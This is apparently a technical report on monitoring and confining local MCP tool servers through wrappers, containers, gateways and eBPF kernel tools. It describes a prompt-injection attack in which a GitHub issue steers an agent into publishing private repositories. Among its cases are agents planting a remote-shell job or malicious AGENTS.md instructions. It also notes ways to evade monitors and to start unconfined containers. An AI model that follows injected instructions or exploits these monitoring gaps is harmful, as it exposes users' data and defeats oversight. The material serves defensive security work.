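Invariant Labs' *Proxying with mcp-scan proxy* describes an `mcp-scan` command that rewrote the configuration files of all supported clients on the machine to send calls through a local gateway, so users didn't have to edit each entry by hand. Some clients had to restart before the change took effect.

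The instructions for mcp-scan 0.4.2 show rules that could block or log calls and results, such as those containing secrets. The command restored the original configuration when it exited, so the protection lasted only while it was running. This makes it better suited to debugging than to permanent use as a company control.

The security company Snyk now develops the program under the name Agent Scan. Snyk describes one mode for single scans and another for regular background scans, but no proxy mode. Agent Scan has to launch a stdio server to retrieve its tool descriptions, so it first shows the user each command and prompts for approval.

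Snyk has moved its control of agents at runtime into hooks, which are checks inside the agent application. Gearscope's *Snyk Agent Scan* (May 2026), a hands-on review, reports a `guard` command that installs these hooks in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Snyk's *Agent Behavior Governance* adds GitHub Copilot and describes checks that use the whole session. Such checks remove the first limitation that Trail of Bits named.

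But hooks work only in applications that support them. In one installation mode for Codex, they stay inactive until the developer accepts a prompt. Snyk also limits each machine to 5,000 checks a day, which several busy agents could plausibly exceed. A wrapper receives less information than a hook but works with any client that can launch a stdio server.

### Engineering traps

A wrapper is easy to write badly, and many of the mistakes look the same to the user: a tool call never finishes.

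#### Unread error output

The server's log messages usually go to standard error. If the wrapper creates a pipe for them, it has to keep reading from that pipe, even if it throws the messages away. On Linux the pipe normally holds 64 KiB. Once it is full, the server blocks the next time it tries to log something and can't send the reply that the wrapper is waiting for.

*The stdio Deadlock Nobody Warned Us About* (2026), a set of slides from MCP Dev Summit, describes a production system that produced nothing for more than 16 hours for this reason. Its child process ran a language model. The slides estimate that llama.cpp, one program that runs such models, fills the pipe after 54 to 107 requests at its default logging level, so a short test would pass.

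On Linux, `/proc/<pid>/wchan` can confirm the diagnosis, since it shows the kernel function in which a process is sleeping. For the stuck server, that function is `pipe_write`.

The remedy is to read the server's standard output and standard error in separate, concurrent tasks. Requests from the client need their own task too, because a large message in one direction could otherwise block messages in the other. If the wrapper doesn't need the server's log messages, it can let the server inherit the wrapper's standard error, so the messages go straight to the client. MCP Dev Summit recommends a test in which the server writes 200 KB of error output, which should finish in under ten seconds.

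#### Output held in a buffer

Programs in many languages send text to a terminal line by line but collect several kilobytes before writing to a pipe. If the wrapper leaves this setting on, a short reply can sit in its buffer while the client waits for it. The client might not send another request until it gets that reply, so there may be no further output to fill the buffer. The wrapper must flush its output after every message, in both directions.

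Long messages cause a related problem. By default, Python's `asyncio` library cannot read a line longer than 64 KiB, and the contents of one large file can exceed that. The code in the slides raises the limit to 4 MiB.

#### Shutdown and crashes

When the client closes the wrapper's standard input, the wrapper has to close the server's. If the client then sends SIGTERM, the Unix signal that asks a process to stop, the wrapper has to pass it on to the server, because the signal reaches only the wrapper unless the client sends it to the whole process group.

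No program can catch SIGKILL, the signal that ends a process by force. If the client sends it to the wrapper, the kernel closes the wrapper's pipes, and a well-written server exits when it reads end-of-file. Other servers may keep running with no client.

A wrapper also has to kill an unresponsive server before the client kills the wrapper. The MCP Dev Summit slides advise waiting ten seconds between SIGTERM and SIGKILL, but the tower-mcp client kills its child after five. Under that client, a wrapper that waited ten seconds would be killed before it could send SIGKILL to the server. For Windows, Model Context Protocol mentions Job Objects, which can end a group of processes together.

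The wrapper also has to handle server crashes. A client should restart a server that exits unexpectedly, but the process it watches is now the wrapper. If the server crashes and the wrapper keeps running, nothing triggers a restart. The simplest solution is for the wrapper to exit too.

#### Cancellations and slow starts

A user may cancel a call while the wrapper is waiting for the policy service's decision on it. If the wrapper forwards the cancellation at once, it reaches the server before the call does. The server would probably ignore the cancellation because it refers to an unknown request, and then carry out the call when it arrives. The wrapper has to drop the waiting call instead.

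A slow wrapper can also make the client choose the wrong protocol version. A client that supports both the old and new protocols can first query a stdio server for the versions it supports. In the official TypeScript kit, according to Model Context Protocol, the client treats a server that doesn't answer in time as a legacy one and falls back to the old handshake. A server that supports only the new protocol would then fail, though nothing is wrong with it. The kit sends this query to a short-lived extra copy of the server, so it launches the wrapper twice. If the wrapper locks its log file, one copy could block the other.

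### Servers without a wrapper

An enforcing wrapper can check every message on the pipe to a server whose entry names the wrapper. Unlike a tool that only inspects messages, it can also refuse to launch the server, for instance if the command specifies an unapproved package version. But it covers only the entries that name it. If Ana adds a second server tomorrow and doesn't wrap it, calls to that server will bypass the wrapper, and the wrapper's log won't show them.

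Installation tools reduce the work but don't remove this weakness. MCPHawk, a recorder for MCP traffic, has a command that finds the servers configured in Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code and puts a wrapper in front of each stdio server it can record. Servers configured in other applications would need to be wrapped separately, and so, presumably, would any server added after the command runs.

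The user usually owns the configuration file and can remove the wrapper from the launch command. Organisations therefore lock client configuration centrally. For example, JFrog's *VS Code* describes a managed policy that lets the editor launch local servers only through JFrog's own wrapper.

The wrapper also normally runs under the same user account as the server. A malicious server may therefore be able to read or change the wrapper's rules, saved approvals and logs if they are in files that Ana can change. An administrator can make the rules read-only for her account and send each log entry to another machine as soon as the wrapper writes it. These measures protect the records more than they protect the wrapper, which is still one of Ana's processes. mcpsnoop advises users to wrap only servers they trust and to run the others in a container.

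### What the server does after the check

A wrapper checks the client's requests and the server's responses, but not what the server does in between. If the model requests `notes.txt`, the wrapper can confirm that the file is in the project folder, but the server opens the file itself, with all of Ana's permissions, and could open others.

The email server `postmark-mcp` added its hidden recipient at this stage. If the harmful update left the tool descriptions unchanged, even the approval system in `mcp-context-protector` would have had nothing to show the user.

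Even a non-malicious server may do more than a rule's author expected. A rule that searches the SQL in `run_query` for forbidden words depends on the wrapper interpreting the query as the database does, and the query doesn't include the code of any stored functions it calls. Giving the server a read-only database account is a much firmer control, because the database enforces it on every query. The equivalent for the file server is to limit which files its process can open.

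## What does running the server in a container add?

A container runtime starts the server and holds its standard streams, so a program attached to those streams can check every call, as a wrapper does. The runtime also limits which files and network addresses the server can reach while it carries out a call, which a wrapper can't do.

### Inspection and confinement

A container is one or more processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine. It has its own network interfaces, process list and file system. The file system comes from a packaged set of files called an image. A mount makes a folder on the host, the machine that runs the container, available inside the container.

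GitHub distributes its local tool server as an image, and a client can start it with Docker, a widely used container runtime:

```json
"github": {
  "command": "docker",
  "args": ["run", "-i", "--rm", "--env", "GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN",
           "ghcr.io/github/github-mcp-server"]
}
```

The client's child process is now the `docker` command. It sends the client's messages through a local socket to the Docker daemon, the background service that runs containers, and the daemon passes them to the server's standard input. The server can't open Ana's files, because the command doesn't mount any. But nothing between the client and the server parses the messages or applies a rule to them.

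Running the server in a container confines it but does not inspect its messages. An enforcing wrapper can inspect them, but it does not confine the server. A product that runs servers in containers may offer both protections, but a user can turn on one without the other.

### Docker's MCP Gateway

Docker's MCP Gateway adds inspection to the container. It communicates with the client over stdio by default, so a desktop application launches it like any other tool server. Collabnix, a community site about Docker, gives this entry for Claude Desktop:

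```json
"docker": {
  "command": "docker",
  "args": ["mcp", "gateway", "run", "--profile", "dev"]
}
```

The client has one child process, the gateway, instead of one per server. According to Docker's *MCP Gateway*, when a tool call arrives, the gateway finds the server that offers the tool and starts it as a container if it isn't already running. It then supplies the credentials, applies the restrictions and forwards the call. The calls stay on the laptop, so a network gateway still doesn't receive them.

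A gateway log that Collabnix reproduces shows how the gateway started a server for Docker Hub, Docker's image registry. Without its labels, and with the options regrouped, the command is roughly:

```text
docker run -i --rm --init
  --network bridge --pull never
  --memory 2Gb --cpus 1
  --security-opt no-new-privileges
  -e HUB_PAT_TOKEN mcp/dockerhub --transport=stdio
```

| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
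| `-i` | Keeps the server's standard input open, so the gateway can write calls to it |
| `--rm` | Deletes the container when the server exits |
| `--init` | Adds a small parent process that passes on signals and cleans up after finished processes |
| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | Stops programs in the container from gaining extra rights, for instance through `sudo` |
| `--cpus 1`, `--memory 2Gb` | Limit the processor time and memory the server can use |
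| `--pull never` | Uses only an image that is already on the machine |
| `--network bridge` | Connects the server to an ordinary container network, with access to the internet |
| `-e HUB_PAT_TOKEN` | Passes one environment variable to the server |

Of these, only `-i` matters for inspection. Most of the others confine the server, and so does the lack of a mount. Passing a single variable also helps, because a server that runs directly on the laptop may inherit Ana's whole environment. Docker's *Securing MCP Servers* points out that such environments often contain access tokens for other services.

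The container's weak point is network access. The same document recommends blocking every destination a server doesn't need and almost never giving network access to servers with file access. But `--network bridge` doesn't restrict destinations, and Docker lists the option that does, `--block-network`, as off by default.

File access has stricter defaults. The user chooses each folder a server may access, and if a tool is annotated as read-only, the gateway mounts the folder read-only for that tool. A false annotation does little harm here, because a server that labelled its delete tool as read-only would only stop that tool from working. If the annotation is missing, the folder stays writable.

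#### Interceptors

The gateway logs calls and scans them for secrets by default. To enforce other rules, the user can add interceptors, which are programs that run before or after each call. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) describes three types: `exec` runs a script, `docker` runs a container, and `http` sends the call to a web service. An organisation could use `http` interceptors to have a central service allow or block stdio calls from every laptop.

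A `before` interceptor receives the tool call as JSON on its standard input. If it writes nothing, the gateway forwards the call to the server. If it writes a result, the gateway sends that result to the client and the server never receives the call. An `after` interceptor also receives the server's reply and can replace it. In the first beta version, the gateway ignored the interceptor's exit code, so a check that crashed before writing anything would have let the call through. Anyone who relies on an interceptor should test what happens when it fails.

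Docker's example is an attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated in May 2025. An attacker opens an issue in a public GitHub repository and hides instructions for agents in its text. When the repository's owner asks an agent to deal with the open issues, the agent follows the hidden instructions to read the owner's private repositories and publish their contents in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read.

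Docker's script stops this by allowing only one repository per session. It records the repository in the first call and refuses later calls that name a different one. The rule's main strength is that it doesn't depend on recognising malicious text, but it also blocks legitimate work that involves two repositories. It also has to cover every tool that can reach a repository, including searches, where the repository's name may be part of a longer query or missing.

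Confining the server wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the server contacted only GitHub, used a token its user had supplied, and carried out the calls it received. Confinement would help against the malicious file server that reads a private key while it returns `notes.txt`. The call in that case is harmless, so only a limit on the server helps.

### ToolHive

ToolHive, an open-source program from Stacklok, lets clients connect to a stdio server over HTTP. Stacklok's *Run MCP servers* explains that `thv run` starts the server in a container and a proxy at a random port on the laptop's loopback address. The proxy relays messages between the client and the container's standard streams. For clients that support only stdio, *thv proxy stdio* documents a command that lets them connect to the running server over stdio.

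ToolHive can also run servers that exist only as packages. Given `npx://@example/sales-db-server`, it builds an image with the package installed and starts a container from it. The user doesn't have to write build instructions or install Node.js.

Stacklok's *thv run* has separate options for inspection and confinement. The inspection options include a filter on tool names, a file of authorization rules, calls to outside web services, and an audit log that is off by default. Confinement comes mostly from a permission profile, a JSON file that lists the folders the server may read or write and the hosts it may contact.

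#### A call to the file server

Suppose Ana wants a file server to edit her project and read a folder of reference material, with no network access. Her profile, `files.json`, would be:

```json
{
  "read": ["/home/ana/reference"],
  "write": ["/home/ana/project"],
  "network": {"outbound": {
    "insecure_allow_all": false,
    "allow_host": [],
    "allow_port": []}}
}
```

She starts the file server from ToolHive's registry with this command:

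```sh
thv run --permission-profile ./files.json filesystem -- /home/ana
```

The last argument tells the server that it may work anywhere under `/home/ana`. A call to read `notes.txt` then goes through these steps:

```text
client  POST to the proxy             read_file, /home/ana/project/notes.txt
proxy   applies any rules Ana has set, then writes the call to the container
server  read(0)                       returns the tool call
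server  openat("/home/ana/project/notes.txt"), read, close
server  write(1, <result>)
proxy   returns the result in the HTTP response
```

The path works because ToolHive mounts the folders in a profile at the same location inside the container as on the host, according to Stacklok's *File system access*. When the server opens the file, the kernel looks up the path in the container's file system, reaches the mounted folder, and opens Ana's file. Now suppose the server is malicious and tries three other things during the same call:

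```text
server  openat("/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519")                 no such file
server  openat("/home/ana/reference/prices.csv", O_WRONLY)  read-only file system
server  connect(<the attacker's address>)                   network unreachable
```

All three attempts fail, although the server's argument permits access to all of `/home/ana`. Inside the container, `/home/ana` holds only the two mounted folders, so Ana's private key doesn't exist there. The proxy plays no part in these refusals. The attempts don't produce an MCP message, so an audit log of tool calls would contain only an ordinary request for `notes.txt`.

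Ana could instead use the `--volume` option, which can mount a folder under a different path, such as `/projects/docs`. The model then has to use that path in its calls, and a request for `/home/ana/project/notes.txt` fails even though Ana has shared the file. This is likely to confuse users who paste paths from their editor.

A mount exposes everything in the folder, including any passwords in a settings file. ToolHive can hide such files if Ana lists them in a `.thvignore` file. Write access is a bigger risk because a malicious server could change a build script in the project, and Ana would later run that script outside the container with all her permissions. She should mount folders read-only where she can, and review the server's changes before running anything it could have edited.

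#### Outbound connections

ToolHive has isolated each server's network by default since version 0.30.1. In the layout that Stacklok's *Network isolation* describes, the server's container joins an internal network that has no route to the outside. Two helper containers, a proxy for outgoing traffic and a DNS server, join both this network and an external one. ToolHive sets the server's proxy variables to the proxy's address, and the proxy permits only the hosts and ports in the profile.

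A server in the container can ignore its proxy settings, but its connections will then fail because the proxy is the container's only route out.

The default rules vary a lot in strictness. A server from ToolHive's registry normally has its own profile, and the profile for GitHub's server permits two GitHub domains on port 443. A server from elsewhere, started without a profile, can contact any host over HTTP or HTTPS. The default isolation protects other services on the laptop from that server but doesn't stop the server from sending Ana's files to a stranger.

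Stacklok's *Who are your MCP servers talking to?* reports a small test of the proxy. A server for fetching web pages had permission to contact only `stacklok.com`. GitHub Copilot used it to fetch that site, but a request for `anthropic.com` failed. The proxy's log records `CONNECT stacklok.com:443` with a time and a byte count, but no page address, because the proxy passes encrypted traffic through without reading it.

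A list of permitted hosts can't stop misuse of a host on the list either. A profile that allowed only Postmark wouldn't have stopped the malicious email server `postmark-mcp`, which sent hidden copies of emails through Postmark.

### GitHub's ban on bare commands

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents as automated jobs on virtual machines. The agent sends its tool calls over HTTP to a gateway, which starts the stdio servers in containers and relays the calls to them. The specification for this gateway forbids it to launch a bare command such as `node files-server.js`. The configuration has to name an image instead:

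```json
"files": {
  "type": "stdio",
  "container": "ghcr.io/example/files-server:1.4",
  "mounts": ["/srv/project:/project:rw"]
}
```

GitHub gives four reasons for the rule: containers isolate processes, make environments reproducible, pin the versions of a server and its dependencies, and behave the same on different machines. Only the first is mainly about security. The others matter to anyone who runs automated jobs, because a server that depends on whatever is installed on the machine will eventually fail.

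The rule ensures that the server runs in a container, but not that the container isolates it well. According to GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the gateway's documentation, one of the gateway's two configuration formats enforces the rule by rejecting any command other than `docker`. The other accepts extra Docker arguments, and the documentation's example is `--network host` with `--privileged`, which removes much of the isolation.

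One of the specification's sample configurations also undermines the third reason. It starts a general Node.js image and uses `npx` to install the file server inside it. The configuration doesn't specify a version of the server, so the container may run different code from one month to the next. The container also needs network access at launch to download the server.

#### Confining the agent too

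More importantly, GitHub also confines the agent, which Docker's gateway and ToolHive do not. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes an agent in its own container, whose internet traffic goes through a firewall and whose requests to the model go through a separate proxy. The MCP gateway runs in another container and is the only component with the tool servers' credentials. If the agent started a tool server, that server would run inside the agent's container, without those credentials and behind the same firewall.

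On Ana's laptop, the client runs outside any container and can launch an extra server with her full permissions, unless the company controls the client's configuration. GitHub's design therefore comes closest of the three to complete mediation, at least for calls that need a credential.

GitHub's inspection rules also deal with the malicious issue earlier than Docker's script does. The gateway can rank issues and other content by the author's relationship to the repository and remove anything below a chosen level before the agent receives it. At the `approved` level, an issue from a stranger reaches the model only if a trusted person has labelled it safe.

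Writes go through a separate server that only stores them. After the agent exits, other programs check the stored writes against limits set in advance, such as a maximum of three pull requests, and remove unwanted content before anything is published. This is a stronger check than deciding on each call as it arrives, because it covers all the changes together. This approach suits automated jobs better than a conversation in which Ana expects an edit to happen immediately.

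### Servers that don't suit a container

A server that controls desktop applications usually can't do so from inside a container, because it needs the display and the operating system's automation interfaces, and a container normally has neither. On macOS and Windows, Docker Desktop runs Linux containers in a virtual machine, so the server can't call the host's automation interfaces directly.

A server that offers the user's shell has a similar problem. It can run commands in the container, but with the container's programs and files instead of Ana's. That may be enough to run a project's tests if the image contains the right compilers, but it won't help if she wants to fix her laptop's settings. Servers for local devices, such as a USB instrument or a camera, can't reach the hardware unless the runtime passes it through.

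A server in a container needs a different address even to reach a service on the same laptop, because `localhost` inside the container refers to the container itself. Under Docker Desktop, the server has to use `host.docker.internal` instead, and ToolHive's proxy blocks that name by default.

Users can loosen the limits to make such servers work, but the settings often open more than the server needs:

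| What the server needs | Setting | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| A remote database with its own protocol | `--isolate-network=false` in ToolHive | Any outside address, because the proxy and its list of hosts no longer apply |
| A service on the laptop | `--allow-docker-gateway` in ToolHive | Every port at the host's address, even if the profile lists only one |
| The host's own network | `--network host` | The laptop's loopback services, and ToolHive drops its network isolation with a warning |
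| Broad access to hardware | `--privileged` | The host's devices and most of what the kernel otherwise denies a container |

The sales database server is a realistic example of the first row. ToolHive's isolation supports only HTTP and HTTPS, so Ana would have to turn the isolation off to reach a remote database. She could then add a firewall rule elsewhere that allows only the database's address. If a server needs a single device on a Linux host, Docker's `--device` option grants much narrower access than `--privileged`.

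GitHub made a similar compromise for the agents themselves. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, many coding agents expect full access to the host and stop working in a plain container. GitHub therefore offers a mode that gives them read-only access to the host's programs and write access to its home folder. This is tolerable on a virtual machine that exists to run jobs, but riskier on a laptop, where the home folder contains private keys.

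A container adds little confinement to a server that needs most of these exceptions. A separate user account and a wrapper that inspects the server's calls may be a better choice, because they don't imply more confinement than they provide.

### An image that chose its own limits

In June 2026, Docker disclosed CVE-2026-55887, a flaw in its MCP Gateway that let an image remove the confinement meant for it. The gateway read a server's name and description from `io.docker.server.metadata`, a text label attached to the image.

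The gateway parsed the whole label into the data structure that also held the server's launch settings, such as mounts and the user account. It then replaced only the image name and added the other settings to its `docker run` command without checking where they had come from. According to CERT-Renater's *Argument injection via OCI image label YAML in Docker MCP Gateway* (2026), which reproduces Docker's advisory, an attacker could use the label to add arguments such as these:

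```text
-v /:/host -u root
```

The first mounts the host's entire file system inside the container, and the second runs the server as root, the account with full permissions. The server could then read or change any file on the host and run its own code there. The gateway's `no-new-privileges` flag didn't prevent this because it stops a program from gaining permissions after the container has started, and the server had them from the start.

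The attack required the user to run a malicious image by its `docker://` address, or to use a catalogue that had taken its details from such an image. It affected versions from 0.21.0 until 0.42.2, which fixed the flaw by reading only descriptive fields from the label. CERT-Renater rates the severity 8.7 out of 10, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026) rates it 8.6 under an older version of the scoring system. Both scores count as high. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) gives 20 May as the date of the first report to Docker, so the fix took about four weeks.

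Interceptors would not have protected the host, because the image could take it over before the first tool call. The cause, untrusted text in a launch command, resembles the one in OX Security's disclosure. Here, though, the user had chosen a product meant to make untrusted servers safer to run.

### Trust in the launcher

A program that starts containers controls what each one may reach, so it needs the power to grant access to anything on the host. With Docker, that power usually comes from the daemon's socket, `/var/run/docker.sock`. The daemon normally runs as root, and any program that can use the socket can request a container with the host's whole disk mounted.

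Running the gateway in a container doesn't change this if the container has access to the socket. Docker's sample setup for interceptors mounts the socket into the gateway's container, and GitHub's gateway requires it. An attacker who took over either gateway could start another container without the limits. GitHub lists its gateway among three privileged containers and warns that if this layer fails, the protections above it may fail too.

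The AI client can often start containers too. If Ana can run `docker` without a password, so can an agent with access to her shell, and it can mount her home folder in a new container. Limits on the tool servers' containers don't restrict what the agent can do in a container it starts itself.

Docker and its alternative Podman can both run containers without root privileges. A compromised launcher then has only Ana's permissions, but these still give it access to her keys and her project. A separate virtual machine is a stronger boundary if it contains only the files the servers need.

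The launcher also has to meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough for people to verify. A gateway that parses catalogues and image labels, manages credentials and serves HTTP is hard to verify. A company could leave that work to the gateway and give the socket to a much smaller program that starts only approved images with fixed mounts. The gateway could then request a server by name, but neither the gateway nor an image label could add a mount.

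## Can the operating system see what the network cannot?

The operating system can see stdio messages. Every message passes through the kernel, so a program with enough privileges on the same machine can record it. Blocking a particular tool call in the kernel is much harder, because Linux handles the message as plain bytes and does not identify tool calls.

### Finding the servers

An organisation can list its tool servers without reading any messages. Configuration files show which servers an application can launch, and the process tree shows which ones are running. On Ana's laptop, part of the tree might look like this:

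```text
editor
 ├─ node files-server.js /home/ana/project
 ├─ npx -y @example/sales-db-server
 │   └─ node sales-db-server
 └─ docker run -i --rm ... github-mcp-server
```

The process tree and the configuration files are both worth checking. The tree includes servers whose entries are in a database that the inventory tool can't read, and the files include servers that aren't running. But nothing in the tree marks a process as a tool server, and an editor also starts compilers and `git`. If the editor starts a server through Docker, only the `docker` command appears under the editor, because Docker's background service runs the server itself in another part of the tree.

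Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product for company computers, has a preview feature that builds such an inventory on Windows. According to Microsoft, it detects a fixed list of AI applications and, for some of them, the configurations of their local and remote MCP servers. It counts each combination of user, device and application once, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders is a single entry. Each entry includes the related process and any MCP servers Defender detected. Microsoft limits the feature to discovery and investigation, so it doesn't raise alerts.

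A configuration entry is also a poor guide to what a server can do. The inventory tool shadow-mcp, whose documentation is hosted by Socket, grades servers by their capabilities. By default it reads only the configuration, because connecting to a stdio server means running its code. A file server can get an A this way, but the same server drops to a D with the `--connect` option, which starts each stdio server and requests its list of tools.

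None of these methods records a tool call. An inventory can show that Ana's editor had a file server available on Monday, but not that the model used it to read `notes.txt`.

### Reading the pipe with MCPSpy

eBPF is a Linux feature that lets a privileged user load small programs into the running kernel and attach them to events such as a file read. The kernel checks each program before it runs, to make sure that it will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't.

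MCPSpy, an open-source monitor by Alex Ilgayev, uses eBPF to record MCP messages. It attaches to `vfs_read` and `vfs_write`, two kernel functions that handle reads and writes for ordinary files and also for pipes. Linux Code Review Hub's *Non‑Intrusive MCP Observability with eBPF*, a summary of an article about the tool, includes some of its code. For a call to the file server, the steps are roughly these:

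1. The client writes the call to the pipe. After `vfs_write` returns, MCPSpy's program in the kernel checks whether the data resembles a JSON-RPC message. If it doesn't, the program ignores it.
2. The program copies the data, the process ID and the process name into a buffer that it shares with the rest of MCPSpy, which runs as an ordinary process.
3. The server reads the call, and MCPSpy records that read in the same way.
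4. MCPSpy matches the write with the read, which identifies the sender and the receiver. It then parses the message and prints it.

The output for this call would look something like this:

```text
12:34:56.789 node[4100] → node[4117] REQ tools/call (read_file)
12:34:56.802 node[4117] → node[4100] RESP OK
```

MCPSpy requires no changes to the client, the server or the configuration entry. This is its main advantage over a wrapper, because it also covers servers that Ana adds later. Ecosyste.ms' *MCPSpy* (2025) documents the first version, which supported only stdio. The tool now also records MCP over HTTPS.

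MCPSpy requires root privileges and Linux 5.15 or later, so it can't monitor a Windows or macOS laptop. It also misses messages larger than 16 KB, and it can't reassemble a message that a program reads or writes in several pieces. If the file server returned a 20 KB document, the log would contain the call but not the result. A malicious server could presumably keep calls out of the log by reading its input a few bytes at a time.

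It's less clear whether MCPSpy handles the socket pairs that Node.js clients use in place of pipes, because its documentation discusses only pipes. On Linux, a plain `read` or `write` on a socket goes through the same two kernel functions, but `send`, `recv` and some other calls don't, so whether MCPSpy captures the traffic depends on how the client and server were written. *Open Source Tool for Linux IPC Inspection* (Lehmann, 2021) describes ipcdump, an older eBPF tool that has separate hooks for pipes and Unix sockets and can print the contents of both. It was an alpha release that relied on internal kernel functions, so it may need changes to run on a current system. Before relying on MCPSpy, an operator should make a few tool calls from each client in use and check that they all appear.

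### Linking the model's request to system calls

A log of MCP messages doesn't show what the server did with them. AgentSight, a tool by Zheng and colleagues, uses eBPF to collect model traffic and system calls and links the two.

AgentSight reads the model's traffic by attaching eBPF programs to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, the functions in common encryption libraries that applications call to send and receive data over TLS. Because `SSL_write` receives the text before encryption and `SSL_read` returns it after decryption, AgentSight can read a `tool_use` block without a proxy or a special certificate. Other eBPF programs record when the agent or any of its descendant processes starts a program, opens a file or makes a connection.

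Suppose the model requests `read_file` with the path `notes.txt`, and a tenth of a second later the file server opens that file. All three of AgentSight's signals (process ancestry, timing and matching text) connect the two events. If the server also opens Ana's private key, only process ancestry and timing connect that event to the request, because the key's file name does not appear in the model's response.

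The timing signal is fragile because AgentSight uses a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's response, and a user who has to approve a tool call will often take longer. AgentSight would then have to rely on the other two signals.

Besides the prompt injection attack described earlier, the researchers tested AgentSight on an agent that kept repeating a failing web search and on six coding agents working together. The trace of the six agents showed them delaying each other by competing for locked files. These demonstrations don't give a detection rate.

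The 2025 version of AgentSight didn't read stdio messages. It learned of a tool call from the model's traffic and of its effects from system calls, and the pipe between them stayed unread. eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight Collector* documents a command in a later version that does read it:

```sh
sudo agentsight debug stdio --pid 4117
```

By default this captures descriptors 0, 1 and 2 of one process. That process should be the server's, because the client's ends of the pipes have other numbers. The operator has to find the process ID first, and the ID changes if the server restarts.

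AgentSight can't read every application's model traffic either. According to Zheng and colleagues, the eBPF method doesn't work for the code editor Cursor, partly because its traffic isn't in JSON. AgentSight instead reads the session files that Cursor saves, which are only as reliable as the application that writes them.

#### Actions that happen later

An agent can write a script that another program runs an hour later, after AgentSight's time window has closed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by labeling everything the agent touches with a number. When an application sends a new prompt to the model, AgentLoupe assigns a number to the thread that sent it. Child processes inherit the number. If a numbered process writes a file, AgentLoupe links the number to the file, and any process that later opens the file gets the number too.

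In one test, an agent installed an hourly job that opened a remote shell for an attacker. The system's scheduler ran the job, so the shell wasn't a descendant of the agent, but AgentLoupe still traced it to the original prompt through the script file. In another, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A later session read the file and ran the command, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions.

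AgentLoupe doesn't record the contents of pipes, and its labels may be less reliable for stdio servers. The client usually starts the file server before Ana types her first prompt, so the server can't inherit that prompt's number at launch. The paper describes how labels pass through files and sockets but doesn't describe how they would pass through an inherited pipe. A server that was already running might therefore open `notes.txt` with the wrong label or none. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels are missing or wrong.

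Both teams measured how much longer three kinds of task took with monitoring turned on:

| Task | AgentSight, tested by its developers | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Each figure comes from only three or five runs, and the two teams used different machines and models. With its labels turned off, AgentLoupe appeared to make compilation 0.1% faster, so small differences in the table don't mean much. Either overhead would be acceptable on most developers' machines.

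### Recording a call and refusing it

MCPSpy can't stop a tool call because its program runs after `vfs_read` has returned, when the server already has the message in memory. An alert could still help an investigator or prompt someone to stop the server, but a file the call targeted may be gone by then.

Linux can refuse what the server tries to do next. The kernel has security hooks, known as Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks, at points where it is about to open a file, make a connection or perform another sensitive operation. Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) explains that privileged users can attach eBPF programs to these hooks to enforce rules across the whole system. Normally the program returns 0 to allow the operation or an error code to deny it, according to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*. With MCPSpy and a suitable set of rules both running, a call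 to a malicious file server might go like this:

```text
client  write(6, <tool call>)                   recorded
server  read(0)                                 recorded, and the server has the call
server  openat("/home/ana/project/notes.txt")   allowed
server  openat("/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519")     refused
server  connect(<the attacker's address>)       refused
```

Some tools kill the process instead. Haesbaert, writing for the security company Elastic, prefers to return an error from an LSM hook and treats killing as a fallback for older kernels and other processor types. Tetragon, another eBPF security tool, can override a function's return value, in which case the function never runs, according to its *Enforcement* documentation. A kill signal sent after a connection has opened may be too late to stop the first data from leaving.

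These refusals resemble a container's limits, but they can apply to a server that runs directly on Ana's laptop. They can also depend on what happened earlier, which a fixed list of permitted files and hosts can't take into account. *ContractWarden* (2026) aims at rules such as blocking outside connections once a process has read a protected file, even if the data first passes through another file or process.

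#### Why the hooks can't enforce rules about tools

GitHub's tool server makes an HTTPS connection to `api.github.com` whether the model calls `search_issues` or `issue_write`. A hook on connections receives the same address in both cases, so it can't allow the search and refuse the new issue. It also can't separate a query that counts orders in the sales database from one that deletes them, because both go over the same connection.

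Linux also has a hook that runs before every read and write, including those on a pipe. The kernel gives it the open file and the type of access, but not the data. A program attached there could block all messages to the file server, but it couldn't pick out the calls to one tool.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents, recommends kernel monitoring only as a backstop for checks that can interpret an action. *AgentKernel* (2026) combines kernel controls with such checks. It first checks the tool call, then uses the result to set a list of permitted system calls before the tool's process starts. This would work well for a tool that starts a new process for each call. A stdio server normally handles many calls in one process, so the list would have to change while the server was running.

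A kernel could in principle check tool calls itself. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an experimental operating system, Anima OS, in which agents run in a sandbox and can reach tools only through the kernel, which checks every MCP call that could have side effects. This design is close to complete mediation, but it requires replacing the operating system.

On ordinary computers, even security products with deep access to the system depend on the AI application for this visibility. Microsoft's *AI agent runtime protection overview* lists two supported agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, and Defender connects to both through their own hooks. In *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, pisinger explains that without these hooks, Defender can still observe what happens on the machine, but later and with less context.

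#### Refusals that the model can't interpret

When an LSM hook blocks a server from opening a file, the server receives an ordinary error such as "permission denied". It may pass the error on to the model, which cannot distinguish a security rule from a broken installation and may try another way to reach the same file.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces rules in the kernel and tells the agent why it refused an action. The researchers replayed 190 short sequences of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three systems that checked only prompts or tool calls detected 34 to 40%, mostly because they missed actions inside scripts and other subprocesses. After a detected violation, the agent went on to comply 97.7% of the time when it received an explanation and 31.4% of the time when it received only a bare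 error.

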